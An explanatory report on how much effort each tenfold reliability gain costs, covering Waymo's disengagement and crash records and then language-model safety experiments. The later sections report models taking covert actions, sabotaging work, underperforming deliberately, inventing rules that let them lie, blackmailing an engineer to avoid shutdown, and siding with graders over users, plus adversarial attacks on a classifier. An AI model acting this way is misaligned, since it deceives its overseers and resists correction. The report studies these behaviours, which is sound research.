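A few severe failures can put a self-driving car company out of business. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped operating its driverless taxis in late 2023 because of safety and regulatory problems, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, now provides more than half a million driverless rides a week. Two public records of its reliability cover how often its cars gave up control during tests in California and how often its driverless cars have crashed.

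### California's disengagement reports

A disengagement occurs when a self-driving car being tested leaves autonomous mode or the employee behind the wheel, called the safety driver, takes over. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how far the cars drove and how often safety drivers took over because of a technical failure or another concern. Together, the companies logged more than nine million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

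The rule covers only tests on California's public roads, so companies don't have to report disengagements in simulations, on private roads or in other states. They also don't have to report them once a car carries customers under a deployment permit.

The table shows how far Waymo's cars drove per disengagement. Each reporting year ends in November.

| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
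| 2015 | about 1,200 |
| 2016 | about 5,100 |
| 2017 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | about 13,200 |
| 2020 | about 30,000 |
| 2021 | just under 8,000 |
| 2022 | about 17,000 |
| 2023 | about 17,000 |
| 2024 | lower than in 2025 |
| 2025 | 19,234 |

Waymo published the figures for 2017 and 2018. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles* gives the 2025 figure, which it reports as an improvement on 2024. That figure is based on 3,346,709 miles and 174 disengagements in the state's data. The 2019 figure comes from subtracting 2018 from a two-year total in a study discussed below. The other round numbers are commonly cited for those years.

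Waymo's disengagement rate fell about tenfold between 2015 and 2019, so the company gained one nine in four years. More than half of that gain came in the first year. From 2019 to 2025, miles per disengagement rose by less than half, a gain of about a sixth of a nine in six years. At face value, this looks like a power law with a very small exponent, or a floor.

### Why the plateau may not mean stalled safety

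Waymo's fall from about 30,000 miles per disengagement in 2020 to under 8,000 in 2021 is a reason to doubt that reading. Its cars are unlikely to have become nearly four times worse in a year, and a change in where and how the company tested them could produce the same drop. Suppose a company drives half its test miles on familiar streets, with one disengagement per 30,000 miles, and half in a new city, with one per 5,000. Its combined figure is one per 8,600 miles. If it had previously tested only on the familiar streets, its published miles per disengagement would fall by about 70% even though its cars had not become worse anywhere.

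New vehicles and new skills have the same effect as new cities. Waymo wrote in its 2018 report that it looks for places that challenge its cars, and that a disengagement there is good because it reveals a problem to solve. On this view, a test program that finds few failures may be testing the wrong things.

The easiest driving also drops out of the disengagement reports when it becomes a commercial service. By September 2025, driverless taxis in California were carrying passengers nearly five million miles a month, all in Waymo cars. One month of this service covered more miles than Waymo's whole year of reported testing. The reports increasingly cover driving that Waymo has not yet released, which is harder by design.

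Companies also count disengagements differently, and many disengagements have little to do with danger. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, explains in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) that companies train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable. Engineers then replay the scene in a simulator to see what the car would have done. Often it would have done nothing wrong. Sometimes it would have drifted out of its lane with nobody nearby, and in a few cases it would have hit something. The software also gives up control when an internal check fails, although most of these faults would be harmless in normal use. Two companies with equally safe cars could therefore report very different numbers.

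In 2025, Zoox drove 1,213,646 miles with 20 disengagements, or one per 60,682 miles, about three times Waymo's distance per disengagement. Nuro drove 157,561 miles with 244 disengagements, or one per 646 miles, compared with one per 2,044 in 2024. Zoox had so few disengagements that, from chance alone, its true rate could be anywhere from about one per 39,000 miles to one per 99,000. These figures don't show whose cars are safer, and the DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

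Finally, a company can lower its disengagement rate by telling safety drivers to intervene less. Zhao and colleagues say that treating this rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because of this incentive. They add that better automation can make safety drivers less alert and more trusting. Disengagements would then become rarer partly because drivers miss moments when they should take over. A developer who measures an AI agent's reliability by how often its human supervisor stops it would face the same problem.

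In February 2026, the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with measures that depend less on a driver's judgment. These include traffic violations, system failures, cars getting stuck, and hard braking, which the proposal defines by the car's deceleration. Companies would also have to report several of these measures, along with miles driven, for cars in commercial service.

### Growth models fitted to the disengagements

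Despite these defects, the reports are among the few public failure records of an AI system that include exposure data, so several teams have fitted reliability growth models to them. Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's data, which contained 528 disengagements. Since the state's files gave only monthly totals, they placed the disengagements at random points within each month and repeated this to see whether the placement mattered. After each disengagement, they used eight models to forecast how far the cars would drive before the next one.

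The models disagreed, so the team compared each model's forecasts with what happened next. A forecast gives a probability for every possible distance to the next disengagement. Once the actual distance is known, an analyst can look up the probability the model gave to a distance that short or shorter. If the model is well calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most of them are low, disengagements happen sooner than the model predicts, so its forecasts are too optimistic.

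Most of the models were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. The Musa-Okumoto model was the best calibrated. It implies that each further nine of reliability takes ten times all the testing so far. The Goel-Okumoto model, which assumes all faults are equally troublesome and so follows the exponential curve, was more optimistic than the others.

Zhao and colleagues then recalibrated the models, using the pattern of past errors to correct each new forecast. For example, if distances that a model had given a 20% chance occurred 40% of the time, the corrected forecast gives them a 40% chance. Recalibration removed most of the bias in most models and brought their forecasts closer together, though it made the Musa-Okumoto forecasts slightly more pessimistic. After the 400th disengagement, four of the recalibrated models largely agreed and were generally more accurate than Goel-Okumoto,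 which remained too optimistic.

At the end of the data, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, the median is 69% of the average, so the average would be between 10,000 and 11,500 miles, a range that includes the 11,017 Waymo reported for 2018. The models described the current rate well, which helps a company plan its tests, but Zhao and colleagues don't recommend them for deciding whether a car is safe. A software change can sharply raise the failure rate, and no growth model can detect this until the next failure.

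From December 2017, companies reported the exact date of each disengagement. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyzes two years of these dates for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, adjusting for each car's monthly mileage. It fits three standard growth curves and a flexible curve that can follow almost any trend. The rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles at Waymo and from 0.2 to 0.05 at Cruise. Pony AI's rate fell from 10 to 0.1, but all of its early disengagements came from two cars that had driven very little. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6.

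Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analyzed the same two years with a simpler model in which each company's rate changes by a fixed percentage every month. They also allowed for clustered disengagements, because Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, which made ordinary error margins too narrow. The intervals in the table are calculated from their corrected standard errors.

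| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) | Time per tenfold cut at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,000 | 224 | −2% (−5% to +1%) | 9 years |
| Cruise | 1,279,000 | 154 | −7% (−9% to −5%) | 2.7 years |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | −14% (−20% to −6%) | 1.3 years |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | +1% (−4% to +5%) | no cut |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. Waymo's trend is indistinguishable from zero, and Pan and colleagues conclude that the right response is to keep monitoring rather than to report progress. This is consistent with the falling curve that Hong and colleagues drew for Waymo. They estimate that Waymo's rate rose for about eight months and then fell, and a model with one constant slope averages the two. Two years and 224 disengagements were too little data to establish a trend of this size. The interval for the change over the whole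 period runs from a 72% fall to a 28% rise.

The data are even less able to show which cost curve Waymo was on. Hong and colleagues compared their curves by a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. For Waymo, the Gompertz curve scored 2,769.70 and the Musa-Okumoto curve 2,769.78, practically a tie. But the two curves predict very different rates later on. The Gompertz rate falls exponentially in the long run, and with the published parameters it falls another tenfold in less than three years after the data end. A Musa-Okumoto curve that halves the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 in the first two years takes 36 more years to cut it tenfold from there.

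Both curves can now be checked against later reports. Extended to mid-2025, the Gompertz curve predicts about two million miles per disengagement, roughly a hundred times what Waymo reported. The Musa-Okumoto curve predicts about 47,500, which is 2.5 times the reported figure. Hong and colleagues did not make these forecasts, and the comparison is rough because the mix of tests changed. Still, the Gompertz curve missed by far more, even though both curves fit the early data equally well.

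A short plateau is no better a guide to the next nine than a short improvement. Zoox's rate was flat between 2017 and 2019, at one disengagement per 1,700 miles, but by 2025 it had improved 36-fold. That is about one and a half nines in six or seven years, similar to Waymo's early pace.

### Driverless crashes and the human benchmark

Crashes are better evidence of safety than disengagements, because they don't depend on a safety driver's judgment. A federal order requires operators to report crashes, including minor ones. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers and updates it as new data arrive. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas.

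The human crash rates come from police records for the same areas, and Waymo weights them by where its cars drive. Both the human and Waymo figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's crash counts in the table are calculated from its published rates and reductions. The 95% intervals are based on those counts and don't include uncertainty in the human rates.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
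|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

Waymo is about three-quarters of a nine better than human drivers on injuries and about 1.3 nines better on serious injuries. The serious-injury estimate is based on three crashes, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.8 to almost 2 nines.

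The choice of which outcome to count affects the failure rate more than any of these differences. Waymo's cars had one disengagement per 19,000 test miles in 2025. Over their driverless record, they have had one injury crash per 1.5 million miles and one serious-injury crash per 90 million. The first and last figures differ by almost four nines, although they describe one company's technology, so a number of nines is meaningful only for a specified type of failure.

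Some of Waymo's choices favor its cars. Human drivers often don't report minor injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars have covered too few miles, and includes almost no driving in snow. Its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

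An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organization funded by insurers, supports the general result. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is large but has grown little over time. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million driverless miles. Total mileage has since grown 38-fold, while the reduction has risen only to 82%. For serious injuries, the reduction rose from 92% in Waymo's data through December 2025 to 95% six months later, but a difference of one or two crashes could account for that.

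Another data set also shows no clear trend. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided self-driving incidents by the autonomous miles that companies reported in California between late 2020 and late 2024. The rate fell slightly, but the drop could easily be due to chance. The incidents came from several states but the miles came only from California, so this is weak evidence either way.

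Waymo may have kept improving even though the ratio stayed flat. Its method of comparison has changed, its cars have moved into new cities, and every total mixes old software with new. The types of crash suggest another reason the ratio could stay flat.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
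| One vehicle only | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo has gained well over a nine on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but only about a third of a nine on front-to-rear crashes, which now make up almost half of its injury crashes. Better driving by a Waymo car can prevent only some of the crashes in which another driver hits it from behind. If the front-to-rear rate stayed the same and every other injury crash disappeared, the total reduction would be only 91%, or about one nine. A larger reduction would take a different remedy, such as gentler braking or changes to other people's cars.

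### Which severities the mileage can settle

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show that they have far fewer injury crashes and airbag deployments per mile than human drivers, since even the pessimistic ends of the intervals are more than 75% below the human rates. The mileage is also enough to show that serious-injury crashes are rarer than with human drivers, but not how much rarer.

It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo counts deaths among serious injuries but does not report them separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate used in the RAND study, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. A driver of average safety would have a 5.2% chance of covering that distance without a death, just above the usual 5%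 threshold for significance. The chance of one death or none is about 20%, so a single death would make the evidence weak.

A large improvement would show up soon. If the death rate in crashes involving Waymo's cars were 80% below the national rate, Waymo would have an 87% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its cars are safer than human drivers after about 580 million miles. The cars had driven 220.6 million miles by the end of March and drove another 50.7 million by the end of June. At that pace, they would reach 580 million in about a year and a half. If the death rate were only 20% lower, driving RAND's 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

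These calculations treat all the miles as evidence about one system. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts this in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). He says Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so the present system may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent because the fleet has grown so fast, and that splitting the data by software version would leave too few crashes to analyze. Both points are correct. When outcomes are rare, a company can seldom get a large enough sample from its current product alone.

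### School buses and a fix that did not hold

Self-driving cars can have an excellent average safety record and still have a specific fault that the company repeatedly fails to fix. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In 2025, Waymo cars in Georgia and Texas slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on while the signals were still active. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that Waymo's recall covers software from the August 20, 2025 release until the November 5 release. This suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse.

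The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating in October. On November 5, Waymo assured Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, that software updates had resolved the problem. The district replied that five more violations had followed. In one, a car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

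Waymo told the district on November 17 that it had fixed the issue. Two weeks later, the company received its 20th citation of the school year, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school, and Waymo refused. When it announced a recall in December, the company said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

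School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest from January 12. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said it had updated every car. The review is not a finding against the company. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so a later fix may have succeeded.

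In this case, finding the fault took little effort, because other people recorded and reported the violations. Fixing it took several attempts, and verifying the fix was harder still. Suppose a car wrongly passes one in every 500 stopped school buses. By the rule of three, engineers would need 15,000 encounters without a violation to show that a fix has cut this rate tenfold. Millions of miles of safe driving may include too few encounters, because most miles contain no stopped school bus. Tests on a closed course could supply encounters faster, but only of the kinds that the engineers think to stage.

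Waymo's cars failed in a similar way in freeway construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into closed areas, and in June it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). It gradually resumed the rides from late July. On November 5, three cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. Six days later, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city.

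Waymo says that the recent freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they added nothing to the crash rates in the table. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to them either. The regulators acted on the harm the next failure might do rather than the harm already done. Similarly, if an AI agent ignores a rule without causing immediate damage, a developer who counts only harmful outcomes records a success, even though the agent may ignore the same rule again when doing so would cause harm.

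### What the gains cost

Public financial figures show only the rough scale of investment in self-driving cars. Waymo announced funding rounds totaling about $11 billion between 2020 and 2024. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, reports Waymo's results together with those of other ventures, so outsiders cannot see how much Waymo spends on reliability.

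Dividing such sums by the number of nines gained gives a misleading cost per nine. On the disengagement series, Waymo gained a sixth of a nine after 2019, which would put the cost of a full nine at tens of billions of dollars. But in those years the money also paid for entering new cities, changing vehicles and building a driverless taxi service, which disengagement reports leave out entirely. Cruise spent billions and lost its product before the improvement earned back the money. Neither case supports or refutes Karpathy's view that each nine takes the same work, because nobody has published how much work went into each one.

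Miles are a better measure of effort for verification. A test mile costs a safety driver's wages, but once the cars went into service, miles with a passenger began to earn fares. Those fares now pay for much of the driving Waymo needs to show that its cars are safe, although *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that nearly half of its miles in California carry no passenger.

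Even so, the next tenfold improvement will take a long time to prove. Waymo has about one serious-injury crash per 90 million miles. Showing that a new version had cut that rate tenfold would take about 2.7 billion miles without such a crash, or 13 years at Waymo's spring 2026 pace. A fleet ten times larger could do it in 16 months, provided the software stayed similar enough for all the miles to count.

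## Experiments that trained language models to misbehave less often

Training experiments on language models come closer than Waymo's public records to measuring how much work it takes to make failures rarer. Researchers choose the training data, know how much they used, and test the model before and after training. They can also check whether an improvement carries over to situations the training did not cover.

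### Redwood Research's injury filter

In 2022, Redwood Research tried to build a system that would never continue a story with someone getting hurt. A language model received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. Redwood left this model unchanged and trained a smaller classifier to estimate the chance that the new sentence described an injury. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and wrote another.

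The filter cut the share of new sentences containing an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%, a gain of almost three nines. Redwood set the threshold so strictly that the filter rejected more than half of all sentences, so the system had to write at least two, on average, for each one it kept. Quality hardly fell. Human raters preferred the unfiltered text 51% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Doubling the computing is a very small sacrifice for almost three nines, but the tradeoff depends on the task. Almost any story can continue without an injury, but a programming assistant that discarded half its answers might discard the only correct ones.

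At a failure rate of 0.003%, finding one failure by chance requires labeling about 30,000 sentences, which Redwood estimated would cost about $10,000. Redwood therefore paid contractors to write story openings and continuations in which the classifier would miss an injury. Software highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. Contractors using it found a failure every 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8. Contractors without it needed only 20 minutes, so most of the saving came from searching deliberately.

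Redwood then retrained the classifier on several thousand of these attacks, a method called adversarial training. Afterward, contractors needed 26 minutes to find a failure with the tools and 44 without them. The failure rate on random stories went from 0.003% to 0.002%, or from three failures to two per 100,000 sentences, which could easily be chance. Contractors made about 4,900 labeled attacks with the tools. If each attack cost $8, Redwood spent roughly $40,000 to double the time attackers needed to find a failure, with no measurable benefit in ordinary use.

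Redwood first presented the project as progress, but later wrote that its tone had been too positive and that the results fell well short of its goal. In a follow-up test, a researcher needed about 40 minutes to produce an injury that the classifier missed. In that sentence, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1%. The classifier had also learned little from the attacks used in training. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it labeled more than 99% of a set of new attacks harmless, although people had found injuries in 79% of the similar examples used for training.

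Redwood attributed this partly to its own choices. The classifier was small, and Redwood updated it only once while collecting attacks with the final tools. Redwood also told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as they could, which led to many borderline cases, such as a character alluding to violence from the day before. Redwood suspected the classifier had learned to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks without getting better at recognizing injuries. The project is therefore weak evidence about what adversarial training could achieve with a larger model and more rounds.

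Many of the filter's failures happened because it didn't understand the text. A classifier that doesn't recognize that a sentence describes an injury will let it through, however strongly it was trained not to. But a model that deceives its user skillfully must understand a good deal about the situation. Redwood saw this as grounds for optimism, because a model that already understands what it is doing only has to refrain from doing it.

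### Anti-scheming training

An experiment three years later dealt with this more capable kind of deception. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describe how the two organizations trained o3 and o4-mini to take fewer covert actions. A covert action here means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The two organizations measured covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer does not share.

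*Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the project, explains the procedure. The researchers wrote about a page of rules, beginning with a ban on covert actions and deception. They showed the rules to the models and gave them tasks that they could complete only by secretly breaking an instruction. They kept the runs in which the model both reasoned about the rules and behaved honestly, then trained the models to reproduce those runs without seeing the rules. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They rewarded only the model's actions, because rewarding honest-sounding reasoning might have taught it to hide its intentions. A model could have earned the full reward by refusing everything, so the researchers mixed in nearly identical tasks that it could finish honestly.

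Covert actions fell to zero or almost zero on the training tasks. The main test used 26 other evaluations, with more than 180 environments, which covered failures missing from the training, such as sabotage and deliberately poor performance. The rate of covert actions on these evaluations fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a gain of about one and a half nines for each model.

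To count the failures, six people spent several days reading the models' reasoning in every flagged case and kept only those in which the model clearly intended to deceive. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a looser count would roughly double all the rates, so the number of nines gained would stay about the same.

Some of the remaining failures were serious. In some, the model never considered the rules, in others it cited them and then broke them, and in a few it invented a rule that allowed it to lie. Apollo Research also tried the anti-scheming training on a version of o4-mini that researchers had first taught to sabotage its successor. The training largely suppressed this hidden goal, but further probing still found cases where the model pursued it. The researchers had not taught the model to resist the training, which a model with firm goals of its own might do.

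The improvement was much smaller in conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT. An internal OpenAI test contains prompts that might lead a model to deceive, for instance by saying it has improved a user's code when it hasn't. Training reduced deception on this test from 31.4% to 14.2%, or about a third of a nine. OpenAI warns that the two results are not directly comparable because it measured this rate differently. It also says it does not fully understand why the gain was smaller.

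One possible reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. After the training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of samples, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini in 5.5%, up from 0.9%. When the researchers removed these remarks from its reasoning, o3 took more covert actions, and when they inserted them, it took fewer.

The rise in such remarks cannot account for the whole improvement. Even if every additional remark had prevented a covert action, the remarks would explain about 2 of the 12.6 percentage points in o3 and 4.6 of the 8.4 in o4-mini. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so these figures are not an upper limit on the total effect of evaluation awareness.

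### Training on reasons and training on cases

The most detailed data on effort come from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which varied the kind and amount of training data and measured the effect on the same three tests. Each test puts Claude in a fictional situation where an unethical act would help it reach its goal. The three acts are blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. The table shows how further training changed that rate. A token is a word or part of a word.

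| Additional training data | Amount | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | about 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | 1% |

In the second and third rows, the AI in the training examples always resisted temptation. For the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions when it wrote its responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to work within established rules, then removed those instructions before training. These responses tended to discuss why the unethical act was wrong, while responses written without the instructions often ignored the opportunity. This change reduced misbehavior much more than a larger dataset of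 the original kind plausibly could have.

In the advice data, the user rather than Claude faces a difficult situation, such as wanting to get around an oversight rule for a good reason, and Claude helps think it through. This dataset of 3 million tokens did as well as one 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. Kutasov and colleagues also describe the result as a misbehavior rate of zero, but their other figures imply about 1%.

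Most of the benefit came from one editing step, in which Claude rewrote its draft answers to better fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. The number of tokens is therefore a poor measure of the effort involved, because datasets of the same size can range from nearly useless to very effective.

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehavior on a separate automated audit, while the model trained on advice did best on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the blackmail test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have credited Sonnet 4.5 with more than a tenfold reduction in misbehavior.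 Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it removes the evidence of a problem and may leave most of the problem in place.

Before the model's chat training, they also trained it on documents about the constitution and stories in which AI systems behave admirably. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, or about half a nine, even though the stories did not target the test scenarios. In related experiments, the rate was still falling when the documents reached 350 million tokens. This method appears to need much more data than the advice training, but the documents address the model's general expectations of how an AI behaves, and their benefits added to those of the other methods.

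### What happens to the gains afterward

Developers usually continue to train a model after making it safer. When the researchers gave the improved o4-mini more training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. Apollo Research calls this a slight degradation, since the original rate was 8.7%. The model kept 94% of its improvement in percentage points, but it lost 0.4 of the 1.5 nines it had gained, where one nine is a tenfold reduction in the rate.

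One measurement cannot show whether later training multiplies the failure rate or adds a fixed amount to it, and the difference could become critical at lower failure rates. If later training multiplies the rate by about 2.7, as here, a developer loses 0.4 nines from any starting point. If it adds half a percentage point, a model that failed once in a million times would afterward fail about once in 200, a loss of nearly four nines.

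Kutasov and colleagues found a more durable effect. They trained a smaller Claude model on the constitutional documents and then applied reinforcement learning, and the model kept its advantage over one that had not seen the documents. But that reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless, so it was a weaker test of durability than training in coding.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found the opposite when it tested training models on documents between their basic and final training. Documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad behavior. The companies used different models and documents, so both results may be right, but together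 they make it hard to predict whether a given gain will last.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) said that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. That would make it harder to confirm failures as the anti-scheming team did, by reading what the model wrote before it acted.

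Reinforcement learning may be one reason gains fail to carry over, because it can teach a model to aim for whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using intermediate versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

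| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the late version, the failure rate changed almost tenfold depending on what the model believed about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, though the strength of the trend varied. These were research versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

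If a model treats each correction as information about what a grader wants in one kind of situation, the correction improves its behavior in few other situations, and the developer needs more corrections for each additional nine of reliability. Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence for this from the anti-scheming project, where training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

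### Which cost curve the results support

On a test the developer already knows, the first one or two tenfold reductions in misbehavior can take little extra computing or data. Redwood's filter needed about twice the computing, and the advice data amounted to at most a few thousand conversations' worth of text. It is much harder to tell whether the next tenfold reduction would take the same amount, because almost all these experiments compare one model before training with one after it, and any of the cost curves can pass through two points.

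Kutasov and colleagues report misbehavior rates at three amounts of training data for one method, the dilemmas with ethical reasoning. The rate was 22% with no such data, about 3% with 29 million tokens and about 1% with 85 million. The table shows what three curves, each fitted to the first two rates, predict for 85 million tokens. The power law has the Musa-Okumoto form, and the third curve assumes a floor of 1%.

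| Curve | Predicted rate at 85 million tokens (observed: about 1%) | Tokens needed for 0.1% | Tokens needed for 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.06% | 79 million | 146 million |
| Power law, a = 1 | 1.1% | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| Exponential with floor | 1.0% | out of reach | out of reach |

The exponential curve looks too optimistic. The other two match the third point about equally well, but one predicts that the rate will keep falling, with each further reduction taking more data, and the other predicts that it will stay at about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues expect that more data would reduce the rate further, which would rule out a floor at 1%, but they had not tested this. The comparison is also uncertain because the percentages are rounded, the margins of error were wide enough that 1% and 2% were hard to tell apart, and all three points come from one model on tests that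 resembled its training.

The advice data fit none of these curves because they come from a different method. Training on them lowered the rate to 1% with 3 million tokens, so a developer who concluded from the larger dataset that further progress needed a billion tokens might have been badly wrong. This supports Kelly's view that the next nine usually takes a new method. If so, the effort needed for each nine depends mostly on how hard it is to find that method.

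AI systems may be making it cheaper to find training methods that reduce misbehavior. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for such methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, saw its scores, then tried again. At about $4 per agent-hour, the search for each failure costs at most about $960 in model fees, plus training hardware.

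Scores rose on all ten failures, and the best methods also helped on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods, and the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. When the agents worked on a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

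In this study, Chen and colleagues record progress against effort, but their scale makes the later nines almost invisible. They report how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one a method closes. If the score is the share of good outputs, the first nine takes up 90% of the scale, and the second and third together take up less than 10%. Going from 50% to 60% looks like substantial progress on a chart, but it is only about a tenth of a nine.

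None of these studies cut a failure rate tenfold several times in a row and recorded what each cut required, and no other 2026 study appears to have done so. The experiment would be affordable for short outputs that a model can grade reliably, since a clean test for a rate below one in 10,000 costs about $30. It would cost far more for agents' covert actions, because each trial is a task of several steps and people may have to read pages of reasoning to decide whether a flagged case was deception. Each round would also need new situations that the model doesn't recognize as tests.

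## Whether several imperfect safeguards multiply their protection

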